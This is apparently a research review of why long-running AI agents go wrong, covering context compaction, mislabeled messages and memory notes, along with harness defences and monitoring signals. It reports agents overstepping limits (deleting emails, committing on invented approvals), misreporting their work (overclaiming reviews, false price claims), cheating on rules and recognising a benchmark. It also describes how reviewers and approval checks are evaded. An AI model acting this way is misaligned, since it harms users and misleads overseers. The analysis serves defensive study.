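Little of this has independent support. TechCrunch reported in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* that it could not verify what happened to the inbox. Accounts of the damage all depend on Yue's posts, but they differ. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the entire inbox was gone, Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* mentions hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists only an attempt.

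None of these accounts includes the summary that OpenClaw wrote, which would show whether the instruction was missing. Yue suggested another possible cause. She had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one. The agent later apologized and admitted breaking her rule, but a model could write that apology from her complaint alone.

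Yue's stop messages may have failed because the model had not yet received them, rather than because it ignored them. *streaming and queue mode*, an unofficial user guide, explains that OpenClaw's default setting held incoming messages until the agent finished its current run. Nobody has established whether she used that setting. OpenClaw's later documentation describes the same setting and another that aborts the run when a message arrives.

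A test version of OpenClaw numbered 24 February, the day after Yue's post, added "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that" to the phrases that halt an agent, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The notes don't mention Yue, but both phrases match her messages. The earlier version probably treated these phrases as ordinary text.

### How often compaction loses an instruction

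Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested Yue's explanation in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) by recreating the situation. They gave gpt-oss-120b an inbox, tools to list, read and delete emails, and the instruction not to act until told. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted message such as "continue" followed. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

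The instruction was missing from 75 of the 100 summaries, and 28 of those 75 sessions (37%) ended in deletions. Of the 25 sessions whose summaries kept the instruction, 2 (8%) ended in deletions. This shows that Yue's explanation of what happened to her is plausible, but doesn't prove it.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, separated the effect of the summary from that of the agent. In each test, an agent read a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, did other work, and then received a request that would break the rule. With the rule still in context, none of the seven models broke it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs. Most of the requests would have been harmless without the rule, and agents that had never seen any rule carried them out 47% of the time.

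Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule in 15 runs of each pair.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked reliable when working from its own summaries but broke the rule in about half the runs when working from another model's. Chen concludes that the summarizer drives the failure. The agent matters too, since Claude broke the rule much less often than DeepSeek when both had DeepSeek's summary. In a further test, GLM broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted the rule and in none once Chen restored it to the same summary.

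Chen deliberately used very short summaries. As the limit shrank from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. Wang and colleagues used more ordinary summaries, but the methods they tested still kept only 17% of instructions on average. However, they built many of their test histories by joining separate conversations on similar topics, with 128 conversations in a typical chat history. A summarizer might treat an instruction from the first conversation as no longer applicable, even though the instruction was worded to cover the rest of the session.

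*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions between people and agents, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. Summaries lost only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. An agent can recover a lost feature request from its half-finished program, but it can't recover a ban on touching a folder from the files. A developer may not notice the loss because the agent can still continue the task. In the researchers' benchmark runs, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same however early the harness compacted their contexts.

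Rules still disappeared in those runs. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. The summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints, yet the first summary was missing an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. About a third of the rules survived ten compactions, whereas only about 2% would have survived (0.69¹⁰) if every summary had lost 31% of the remaining rules. More survived probably because the models differed so much. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex were missing 2.73 rules on average, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 were missing 0.51.

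### When the summary fails altogether

Compaction can also lose the agent's own progress. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to carry out long tasks in a Linux terminal. In one training campaign, the summary length they requested did not fit in the available context, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. When an attempt failed, the harness used a short fragment of the history instead.

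The agents repeated work they had already finished. Their average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more of them ran out of time. Training still produced rewards, so the fault was not obvious. Yang and colleagues point out that longer runs can also mean useful extra work, and that penalizing length would not have fixed the memory failure.

The mismatch was a configuration error, but it may be an easy one to make. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that the length of model-written summaries becomes harder to predict as the context grows.

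### Reasoning that disappears between turns

On 26 March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. By then the server no longer had its earlier computation and had to process the whole history again, so the harness would first delete Claude's older reasoning to shorten it. The harness was supposed to do this once, but a bug made it repeat the deletion on every later turn of the session, according to Anthropic's April postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

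Each request then kept only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current work disappeared. Users complained that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. It had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments hid it. This is the best-documented case of a harness fault that looked like a failing model. Anthropic does not say how many sessions the bug affected, and the bug can't account for every complaint, because two other changes that spring also made Claude Code worse.

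Some models seem to depend on their old reasoning more than others. When Salle and colleagues deleted that reasoning before each summary, GPT-5.4's score on replicating research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex showed no such drop. They tested only three papers, so the difference between models is uncertain.

An agent may also be unable to tell that its reasoning is gone. One commenter on *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* asked Claude Opus 4.8 whether it could see its reasoning from earlier turns, and it said it was uncertain. When the commenter had it solve a problem in its reasoning and asked for the solution a turn later, it claimed it could not retrieve the solution. The commenter warns that this was not a rigorous test and that Claude may have been trying to please.

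### Notes without an author or a date

External notes survive compaction, but they often omit where the information came from. Suppose a website mentions that a customer lives in Seattle, and the agent saves "The user lives in Seattle." A week later, the agent can't tell from the note whether the customer said this, and it may change the delivery address.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this authority collapse. They wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair made the same claim, but in one the user stated it, and in the other it came from a source that could not authorize the later action, such as a third party's report or the assistant's own suggestion. They then had seven models write notes under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from existing memory systems.

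In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one note gave a claim more authority than its source allowed. The other combination avoided this error only because it saved none of the claims that lacked the user's authority. On average, the models saved 26% of such claims, and about two-thirds of those notes misrepresented the claims' authority.

Source confusion enters the record when a saved note attributes the agent's own suggestion to the user. An agent that later reads "The user decided to switch suppliers" has no way to discover that switching was its own idea. Even a model that tracked message roles perfectly would act on the note.

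A missing date does similar damage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment in which agents added notes without removing old ones. Once earlier facts had reversed, these agents did worse than agents with no memory. Agents stayed accurate when the system withdrew notes that later information contradicted.

### Messages under the wrong label or in the wrong channel

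Some harnesses put text under a message role that doesn't match its author. The one Yang and colleagues used sends the output of every terminal command as a user message. When a command prints a file, the contents are therefore labeled as if a person had typed them. Some chat templates keep only the reasoning after the latest user message. With this harness, they would delete the agent's earlier reasoning after every command, even in the middle of a long chain of tool calls.

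OpenClaw's release notes list fixes for several related faults. One improves the filter for "echoes" in iMessage, presumably to stop the agent's own messages from coming back to it as incoming ones. Another stops the harness from inserting made-up tool results after an interrupted turn.

Other fixes concern where messages go. In sessions shared by several channels, a reply meant for one channel could end up in another. Results of background checks could reach people's direct messages, and the model's reasoning could reach WhatsApp contacts as if it were a reply. An observer might take any of these errors for audience confusion, although the model may have been right about whom it was answering. The notes contain no information on how often these errors happened.

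Another problem arises when several people share one channel, because the standard message roles include only one label for users. If the harness doesn't add names, the owner's "yes" and a visitor's "yes" appear identical in the model's input. OpenClaw is meant to be a personal assistant for one person, and the same release added a warning for set-ups that seem to have several users.

In rare cases, the model's behavior depends on text that is in neither the log nor the request. When a harness cancels a step and returns to an earlier point, the server may keep its stored computation for the deleted text. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests of open models in which this leftover computation changed a decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the computation from the actual request fixed all 25. The problem can occur only on servers that keep a session's state after a cancellation.

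### Repairs in the harness

The simplest repair for a lost rule is to keep it out of the text that the harness compacts. Chen's version, called constraint pinning, copies the rules word for word into the context after every compaction. Pinning added about 47 tokens and reduced violations from 30% to zero across the seven models. The three models that Chen tested further completed 99% of permitted requests with pinning, so it didn't make them overcautious.

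Putting a rule in the system message worked equally well, because harnesses often leave that message unchanged. When the same rule came from a user message, as Yue's did, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to decide which sentences are standing instructions. The model reads each user message as it arrives and copies these instructions to a separate list, which the harness adds after the summary. The list kept over 90% of instructions in all three types of conversation they tested. When agents had to choose between an action that followed an instruction and one that broke it, they chose correctly about 54% of the time with the summary alone, hardly better than guessing, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list added.

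The alternative of saving the full history to a file didn't raise any model's score in Salle and colleagues' tests, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on replicating papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. These tests measured task performance, not whether agents lost rules. But a saved history may not help with lost rules either, because an agent that has lost a rule has little reason to look for it.

For notes, the remedy is to save each claim with its source. Zhan and colleagues used a model to find the message that best supported each note, and a program labeled the note according to that message's role. In tests that ran from the original conversation to the final action, unauthorized actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while success on permitted tasks stayed at about 40%.

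Shah and Kathrotia go further and recommend storing approvals outside the context, where the agent can't edit them, and having the harness check each action against them. In Yue's case, the delete command would have failed without a recorded approval, whatever the summary contained. Such controls seem uncommon. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of agents' instruction files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness.

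### When the record is sound

Pinned rules and labeled notes help only if the model uses them correctly, and models also fail when the record is intact. Ranjan and colleagues' models could barely tell their own words from supplied ones while both were in their context. Gamage's models gradually stopped obeying a ban that the software had not removed. In Salle and colleagues' runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so it can't have started because compaction lost the rules. They suggest that cheating may even cause rules to be lost, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little incentive to include it in the summary.

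Restoring the missing text doesn't always prevent the error either. Wang and colleagues repeated the inbox experiment with the same summaries but restated the instruction in the next user message. The agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. At least one summary had misdescribed a request for suggestions as a task to delete promotional mail and spam, so some agents may have had both a clear instruction and a false description of the task.

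Pinning has a similar limit. When Chen added a message that falsely claimed to come from the operator and to cancel the pinned rules, violations rose from zero to 17%. Adding a note that nothing in the conversation could override the rules reduced violations only to 10%. The record correctly showed where the rules came from, but the models sometimes followed the false message anyway.

Harness faults are also harder to separate from model faults than this explanation implies, because in most harnesses a model writes the summary, often the same model that is doing the task. Under the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 keeps most of the rules and GPT-5.3-Codex drops nearly all of them, so the difference lies in the models.

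A damaged record also explains omissions better than inventions. Without Yue's instruction, deleting old mail is a reasonable way to clean up an inbox. But no missing line would make it reasonable for Claudius to describe a conversation with Sarah, a colleague who doesn't exist. A gap in the record may have prompted the invention, but the model still supplied the name and the conversation. A harness can block email deletions that lack a recorded approval, whether the model lost the rule or misread it. It can't similarly stop an agent from believing that Sarah exists, although it could block emails to her.

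## What the evidence says where these views disagree

The five explanations often predict the same failure. An agent that breaks a rule may have used a long context badly, copied its own earlier violations, or worked from a summary that left the rule out. The explanations differ on three questions whose answers call for different repairs: whether the context's length or its content causes the failure, whether a model that obeys the wrong speaker has misread the label or ignored it, and whether the model or the harness is at fault when an agent obeys its own message.

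### Length or content

The best-known evidence comes from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which gave each agent $500 to run a simulated vending machine and charged it $2 a day for the machine's location. The agent had to find wholesalers with a search engine, order by email, set prices and keep the machine stocked. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a formula determined sales from factors including price, weekday and weather. A subagent did the physical work, such as moving goods from storage to the machine. Most runs used about 25 million tokens over as many as 2,000 messages, but at each step the model received only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. For anything older, it had to rely on notes it had saved.

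Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of nine models, ended with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. A person new to the task made $844 in a single attempt. But Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, and every model had runs that collapsed.

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent treated its order as delivered while it was still on the way, so its instructions to stock the machine produced errors. A run ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row, but Sonnet treated ten days without sales as the condition. At message 190 it searched the web for emergency contacts, and soon afterwards it appealed to an "Executive Team". At message 245 it announced that the business was closing.

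The daily fee continued. Sonnet took it for theft and at message 359 reported a cybercrime to the FBI. When the harness sent its standard reminder to continue the mission, Sonnet replied that "The business is dead". Its later replies cited federal law and then the laws of physics, and the last one, message 1,076, was empty. By its own count, Sonnet had lost $24 and still had $476. It could have fixed the original problem by waiting for the delivery.

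This resembles the invented shop's missing sparkling water, with one false belief making each later step seem reasonable. Most of the other collapses also began with a misread delivery. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent later began describing tool calls in words instead of making them and continued for about 1,300 messages, as if copying its own mistake. Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, recovered. Long after declaring that its business had failed, it began to write about itself in the third person. In the course of this story, it reread an old email and correctly concluded from the date that its goods had come.

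Backlund and Petersson tested whether full contexts caused the collapses by comparing the average day each model's 30,000-token window filled with the average day its sales stopped. The correlation was only 0.167. Sonnet kept selling goods for 51 days after its window filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its window filled. Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input length can't be the only cause.

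The correlation is low because of one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but filled its context window only on day 111. Its average and worst results are identical, so its figures may come from a single run. Across the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Even that is weak evidence that context length causes models to stop selling, because a model that uses many messages per simulated day will both fill its window and stop selling on an earlier day.

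The cap on the window is a more serious problem. Once the window was full, the harness dropped the oldest text to keep the context at about 30,000 tokens. If a context of this length created a 2% risk of collapse each day, the average wait would be 50 days, almost exactly Sonnet's delay. Length could therefore still be the cause of a collapse that happens long after the window fills. Du and colleagues found large losses at 30,000 tokens, so this is not a short context. Dropping old text is another possible cause, because an agent may lose the email it needs.

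In one of Backlund and Petersson's own tests, GPT-4o mini did worse as its context window grew from 10,000 to 30,000 to 60,000 tokens. This suggests that length hurts performance, but a larger window also keeps more of the agent's failed attempts in context, so the test doesn't separate the effect of length from that of content.

Some failures come too early for length to be a likely cause. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) keeps a simulated year of tool traffic in the context of an agent that runs an online shop. Four of the 18 models went bankrupt in some runs, and two GPT-5.5 runs ended this way as early as day 17, before the shop had received any revenue. These agents may have managed their cash badly without being confused about their record.

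*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how a false belief persists. Eight models each ran an online shop for 365 simulated days, three times in each of two harnesses. The simulation used records of 98,843 real products from the Chinese wholesale marketplace 1688. Both harnesses compressed long histories, and each model wrote its own summaries.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 decided that removing weak products would send more customers to the others. Demand for each product was separate, but the idea stayed in the agent's memory, and its product range shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. In another run, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered day 285 as the end of the year. It stopped filling empty slots on day 282, when 83 days were left, and noticed the error only after day 285 had passed. Compressing the history didn't remove these beliefs, which suggests that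 the history's content mattered more than its length.

Other agents in the study became less active over the year. They could act twice a day, and in the simpler harness Qwen3.7-Max used 68% of these opportunities in the first quarter but 23% in the last. One Kimi K2.6 agent concluded on day 104 that its shop could not recover, and it did nothing at 355 of the remaining 523 opportunities. Three people without e-commerce experience stayed active all year and earned far more, and the best combination of model and harness reached only 27.3% of their average final assets. The agents' decline in activity could come from either cause, since their contexts held both more text and a growing record of inactivity.

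Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, sorted long-task failures by type. (This is a different team from the one that recreated the deleted inbox.) They lengthened tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, either by adding necessary steps or by combining several tasks, and collected more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. Success usually held up for the smallest extensions and then dropped sharply. A model acting as judge assigned the failures to seven types:

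- misjudging the environment
- misunderstanding the instructions
- bad planning
- building on earlier errors
- making false assumptions
- ignoring a constraint that is still in the context ("catastrophic forgetting")
- losing information that is no longer in the context ("memory limitation")

The first four of the seven types accounted for 72.5% of failures, so most failures were not simple losses of information. However, a judge can't determine from a transcript whether a long context caused a bad plan. The judge's labels agreed well with one human annotator's on 40 failed runs, but two human annotators agreed less well with each other. Source confusion also has no type of its own, so attributing a message to the wrong person would probably count as a false assumption.

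The content of the record seems to explain how these breakdowns begin better than its length does, though length may make an agent less likely to notice and recover. Researchers could test this by making two copies of a run just before it collapses, then correcting the false note in one without changing the length, and removing unrelated text from the other while keeping the note. If length is the main cause, removing text should help more.

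### Newer models over a simulated year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. It also gives agents better tools for notes and reminders. The table combines its leaderboard with later scores from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and from a Chinese news article, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

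| Model | Average balance after one year, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse. Long runs therefore don't inevitably cause the collapses seen in older models. This is weaker evidence about long contexts, because the new version also seems to cap context length. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an unofficial summary, puts the limit at 69,000 tokens.

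High earnings can also hide confusion. Andon Labs notes that models "misremember prices all the time", yet an agent can still make a good profit. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most in *E-Commerce Bench* but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. Epoch AI reports an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 on Vending-Bench 2, which leaves plenty of room for costly mistakes.

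A low score doesn't necessarily indicate confusion either. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the benchmark and recalled details of its design. The model suspected that its trading partners were not real, placed only small orders and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Its suspicion was correct, since the suppliers were simulated, unlike Claudius's belief in a colleague who didn't exist. Andon Labs attributes only part of the low score to this caution.

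In a job with no end date, a lower failure rate means a later first failure. If a new model makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 steps instead of once in 1,000, its first will come after ten times as many steps on average, perhaps when its operator has stopped checking.

### Misread or ignored

An agent that treats a sentence it wrote as an order from its owner may have misread who wrote it, or it may have correctly read the label identifying the writer and acted on the sentence anyway. Better labels would prevent only the first error.

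The best evidence that models misread their context comes from open models, whose activations often follow the style of a text instead of its label. The evidence that models sometimes read the context correctly and still act wrongly comes mostly from stronger models. For example, GPT-5.5 leaked private information to a group whose members it could name, and Claude Fable 5.1 sent a subagent orders in the user's name.

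Behavior alone may not show whether a model is confused or lying. In one Vending-Bench 2 run described by Andon Labs, Claude Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda. Thirteen steps later, it told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, a discounted price it had asked for but not received. A model that mistook its own offer for the supplier's quote would have written the same email.

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie if the true figure was in the model's context or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. The first condition is too weak to show intent, because models often fail to use facts in their context. The second is stronger. In another run, Opus 5.5's reasoning showed it calculating new prices, which came to about 79% of what it had really paid, and it then presented them as a former distributor's. Confusion about the source can't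 explain that calculation.

A simple formula shows why improving one ability may change the kind of failure that remains. Let m be the probability that an agent misreads a false approval as the user's. Let a be the probability that it acts on the approval after misreading it, and b the probability that it acts after reading it correctly. Then

P(acts) = m·a + (1 − m)·b

Suppose an agent mistakes 10% of false approvals for the user's. It acts on 90% of those, and on 2% of the ones it correctly identifies as not the user's. Overall, it acts on about 10.8% of false approvals, and it had correctly identified about one-sixth of the ones it acts on. If better training lowers the 10% to 1% and the other rates stay the same, the agent acts on only 2.9% of false approvals, but it had correctly identified more than two-thirds of those. These numbers are invented, but they show how a stronger model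 could fail much less often while its remaining failures become harder to catch by asking it who wrote the message.

A researcher could estimate m by copying the agent's context just before it acts and asking the model, in that copy, who wrote the approval. The answer would not be conclusive, because a model can deny writing a message and still act as if it had written it, as Qwen3.8-27B did in the guessing game. The researcher would also need to change the approval's apparent author and see whether the agent's action changed.

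### Model or harness

When an agent obeys a message it wrote itself, the fault may lie with the model for writing or obeying the message, with the harness for storing it under the wrong label, or with both. The screen doesn't show which of these happened. Dwyer's and Young's reports establish that agents acted on invented messages, but not which labels those messages had in the models' input.

The result could depend heavily on the combination of model and harness. In Shi and colleagues' simulation, Hermes, a harness with added tools for memory and planning, raised final assets by 53.3% on average compared with a minimal harness. Qwen3.7-Max gained 187.8%, while Kimi K2.6 lost 4.1%. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of long-running agents, regard the division of credit between model and harness as an unsolved measurement problem. For a single false message, however, a replay test could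 largely settle the matter. It has four steps:

1. Look for the message in the server's record of the tokens that the model generated. If it isn't there, the harness inserted it, perhaps from another session.
2. Examine the surrounding tokens. The model may have written "Human:" as ordinary text within its own turn, or it may have produced the control tokens that end its turn and open a user's. A harness should normally stop the model at the end of its turn, so in the second case both may be at fault.
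3. Find out whether the model read the message back before acting. If it wrote the message and the tool call in one uninterrupted output, the harness had no chance to mislabel anything in between. Otherwise, check which label the message had in the next request.
4. Replay that request many times with the original label and many times with the correct one, leaving everything else unchanged. The replay must include any reasoning text the model had, and the server must process the whole request afresh.

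Suppose the harness stored the message under a user label and the agent obeys it in 60 of 100 replays. If correcting the label reduces this to 20 of 100, the harness caused most of the obedience, although the model still wrote the message. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, since its standard error is about 6 percentage points. If the agent still obeys in about 60 replays, the wrong label made little difference.

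If the label was already correct, the researcher can instead put the message under a user label to test whether the model responds to labels at all. Another version should keep the correct label but rewrite the message in the assistant's usual style, for example by changing "Please deploy" to "Deployment is the next step." If the model then follows the message less often, it was relying partly on style to identify the speaker.

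The reports of false user messages don't include such a replay. Users generally can't run one on Claude because they don't have the raw tokens, but Anthropic could, and anyone could run one on an open model. Similar experiments have worked for other failures. Luo and Laban eliminated echoing by relabeling the speakers, and an agent stopped breaking a lost rule when Chen restored it to the summary.

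For now, the model seems a more likely source of the false messages than the harness, since similar ones appeared in both Claude Code and Cursor. It is still unclear why the agents obeyed them. Stronger models won't necessarily solve this, because a model that follows labels closely will be less likely to mistake the source of a correctly labeled message but more likely to trust one that the harness has mislabeled.

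### The five views compared

The predictions below are those that best distinguish each view from the others.

| View | What it predicts | What supports it | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses long contexts badly | Adding irrelevant text causes failures even when the record is correct | Du and colleagues found losses even with blank filler; GPT-4o mini did worse at Vending-Bench with a larger window | Some agents fail early; length doesn't explain why an agent invents a colleague or a user's reply |
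| The model doesn't reliably register who is speaking | Changing a message's style changes its apparent author, even under the same label | In probes, style outweighs labels; many open models fail to recognize their own messages | Some models recognize nearly all their own neutral messages; misreading doesn't explain why a model writes the user's line |
| The assigned role gives way | The model's activations move away from the assistant before it fails | Steered models claim human biographies; customer agents start acting as sellers | Most false user messages come from coding agents, and coding kept the tested models close to the assistant |
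| The agent's own output misleads it | Correcting an earlier false statement prevents later errors, even at the same length | Planted errors lead to more errors; Vending-Bench agents collapsed after misreading one delivery | It doesn't explain the first false statement; replacing earlier replies recovered only about a seventh of the lost performance |
| The software loses or mislabels the record | Restoring the text or correcting the label prevents the failure | Deletions without approval rose after compaction; restoring a lost rule stopped violations | Models also fail with intact records; some agents deleted emails even after the user restated the instruction |

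## Warning signs in the transcript and the logs

An operator who runs an agent on Claude or GPT can read the agent's output, its tool calls and whatever else the harness records, but not the model's activations. Six kinds of signal in these records could reveal confusion. They differ in which kind of confusion they reveal and how much the agent can do before they appear.

| Signal | Confusion it can catch | Earliest warning |
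|---|---|---|
| Permission checked against a log | Source confusion about an approval | Before the action |
| Telltale text | Invented user messages, claims to be human, nonexistent people | As the agent writes it |
| Claims and commitments checked against records | False or contradictory accounts of the agent's own history | At the first false claim or broken promise |
| Stalled progress | A false belief that keeps the agent stuck | After several wasted steps |
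| Questions to a separate copy | Source confusion, audience confusion, a lost role | At the next scheduled question |
| A second model reading the transcript | In principle, any of them | Before an action, or after the run |

### Checking permission against a log

Dwyer reproduces a case from a user called nathell, in which Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and took its own question as the user's approval. (To commit is to save changes to a project's history.) A harness could have prevented this with a log that only the harness can write to:

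1. Claude issues the command to commit. Committing is on a list of actions that need permission, so the harness holds the command.
2. The harness searches its log for a message in which the user approves a commit. It considers only messages that arrived through the user's own channel.
3. The question is in the log, but as the model's output, and no message from the user follows it.
4. The harness refuses the command and tells Claude that the user has not answered.

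The harness has to record each message's origin where the message enters the system, for instance at the keyboard or the mail server. If it copied the labels from the model's input instead, the check would not detect the error Dwyer first suspected, in which the harness stores the model's own words under a user label.

According to *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that runs. The paper cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production systems relied on approvals during a run, and it describes several ways approvals can fail. If the agent asks for a "yes" in a chat, anyone who can write in that chat can answer. If the agent writes the approval request, the person approves a description that may not match the action.

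*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested a strict version of the check on browser agents. A note on a web page steered the agents into giving a third party access to the user's account, and without a defense, all 73 attacks succeeded. With an added instruction that only the user's task could authorize access, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded. In the strict version, the harness set the list of allowed accounts and addresses from the task before the agent started, and the service compared each request with that list. The agent still sent the forbidden request in all 70 attack runs, but the service rejected every one, and it accepted the legitimate requests in the control runs. The check doesn't depend on where a supposed approval came from, so it should also stop an agent that invented the approval itself.

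Real approvals are often too vague to match exactly to an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a looser check: a second model reviews risky actions before they run. This reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. This also removes any approval the agent wrote to itself, as long as that text is correctly labeled as the agent's.

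The reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees. It let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, although with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user had written "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which doesn't authorize overwriting the project's shared history. Checking the log can confirm that such a message is real, but somebody still has to decide which actions it permits.

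The same system did much worse in an independent test on server-maintenance tasks, with instructions of varying specificity. It missed 81% of unauthorized actions and blocked 19.8% of acceptable ones, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The published counts imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the reviewer, probably because Claude Code allows some actions, such as edits inside the project folder, without review. The article is a second-hand summary, and a Claude model did much of the grading, so the figures may not be exact.

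Permission checks can also fail when an agent delegates work. Within a subagent, the main agent's instruction has the user label, so everything the subagent does seems authorized. Anthropic therefore also reviews the instruction when the main agent sends it. A permission check also misses actions that nobody listed as needing permission. The agents in Young's report changed how they monitored training runs, which many operators would let an agent do without asking.

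### Telltale text

A simple program can search each output for text that an agent should never write. If it runs before the harness executes any tool calls in that output, it can stop the first action based on an invented message. The invented messages in Young's report began with "Human:", so a search for that label would have caught them. It would have missed the false approval described in the comments on the same post, because that text began "Yes, please commit" and had no label. It would also raise false alarms whenever a coding agent quotes a transcript or writes chat software.

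Checking names against Andon Labs' staff list would have triggered an alert when Claudius first mentioned Sarah, before it claimed to have a body.

An alarm for every unknown name would go off too often for a shop agent, which constantly meets new customers and suppliers. It would be better to check only the people the agent says it has spoken to or is about to write to. Claims to have a body are harder to search for, because an agent may write "I looked at the shelves" when it has only read a stock list.

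An agent sometimes loses its role without any obvious sign in the transcript. For example, an agent playing a hotel's customer may start to talk as if it were the hotel, but the phrases it uses are ordinary and polite, and most such conversations still end in a completed deal.

### Comparing claims with the record

If an agent says that it sent an invoice, the harness can look for the tool call that sent it. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses a similar rule, classifying an answer as fabricated if the agent reports values or a successful change without running any tool, or claims a change that never succeeded. The second condition would have caught OpenClaw's false claim to have saved a script. A harness can apply such a rule without determining whether the agent was confused or lying.

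Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) applied a similar check to twelve models in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. The agents reviewed collections of files that fit within their context windows, such as the code of a billing service. A program counted a file as touched if at least one line found only in that file had entered the agent's context. A judge model then compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files.

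In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent gave a misleading final report, either claiming a complete review or not disclosing that it had left files untouched. The rate of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file.

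These rates may be higher than in everyday work, because the researchers made the tasks demanding after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. The check is lenient enough to accept claims of a complete review from runs that touched every file, though 17.8% of those runs had read less than half of the lines.

In a long job, the harness should check claims as they appear instead of waiting for the final report. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a booking agent that clicked on a page and wrote that it could see the reservation details, although it had not taken the snapshot that would have shown them. It then created two real calendar events for the flights and told the user that the booking was complete. Checking the first claim could have prevented the calendar events.

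*StateMirror* (2026) aims to catch errors even earlier, in the tool call itself. It reports 9,595 confirmed hallucinated calls among 120,801 actions by coding agents, or about 8%. The harness had rejected about half of these calls as invalid. Most of the sampled runs had failed, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower.

All these checks need a complete record. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which analyzed 20,574 real coding sessions, lists common false alarms from a model that read chat logs. One is that the agent never did a task, when it may have done the work outside the visible log.

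### Keeping commitments outside the model

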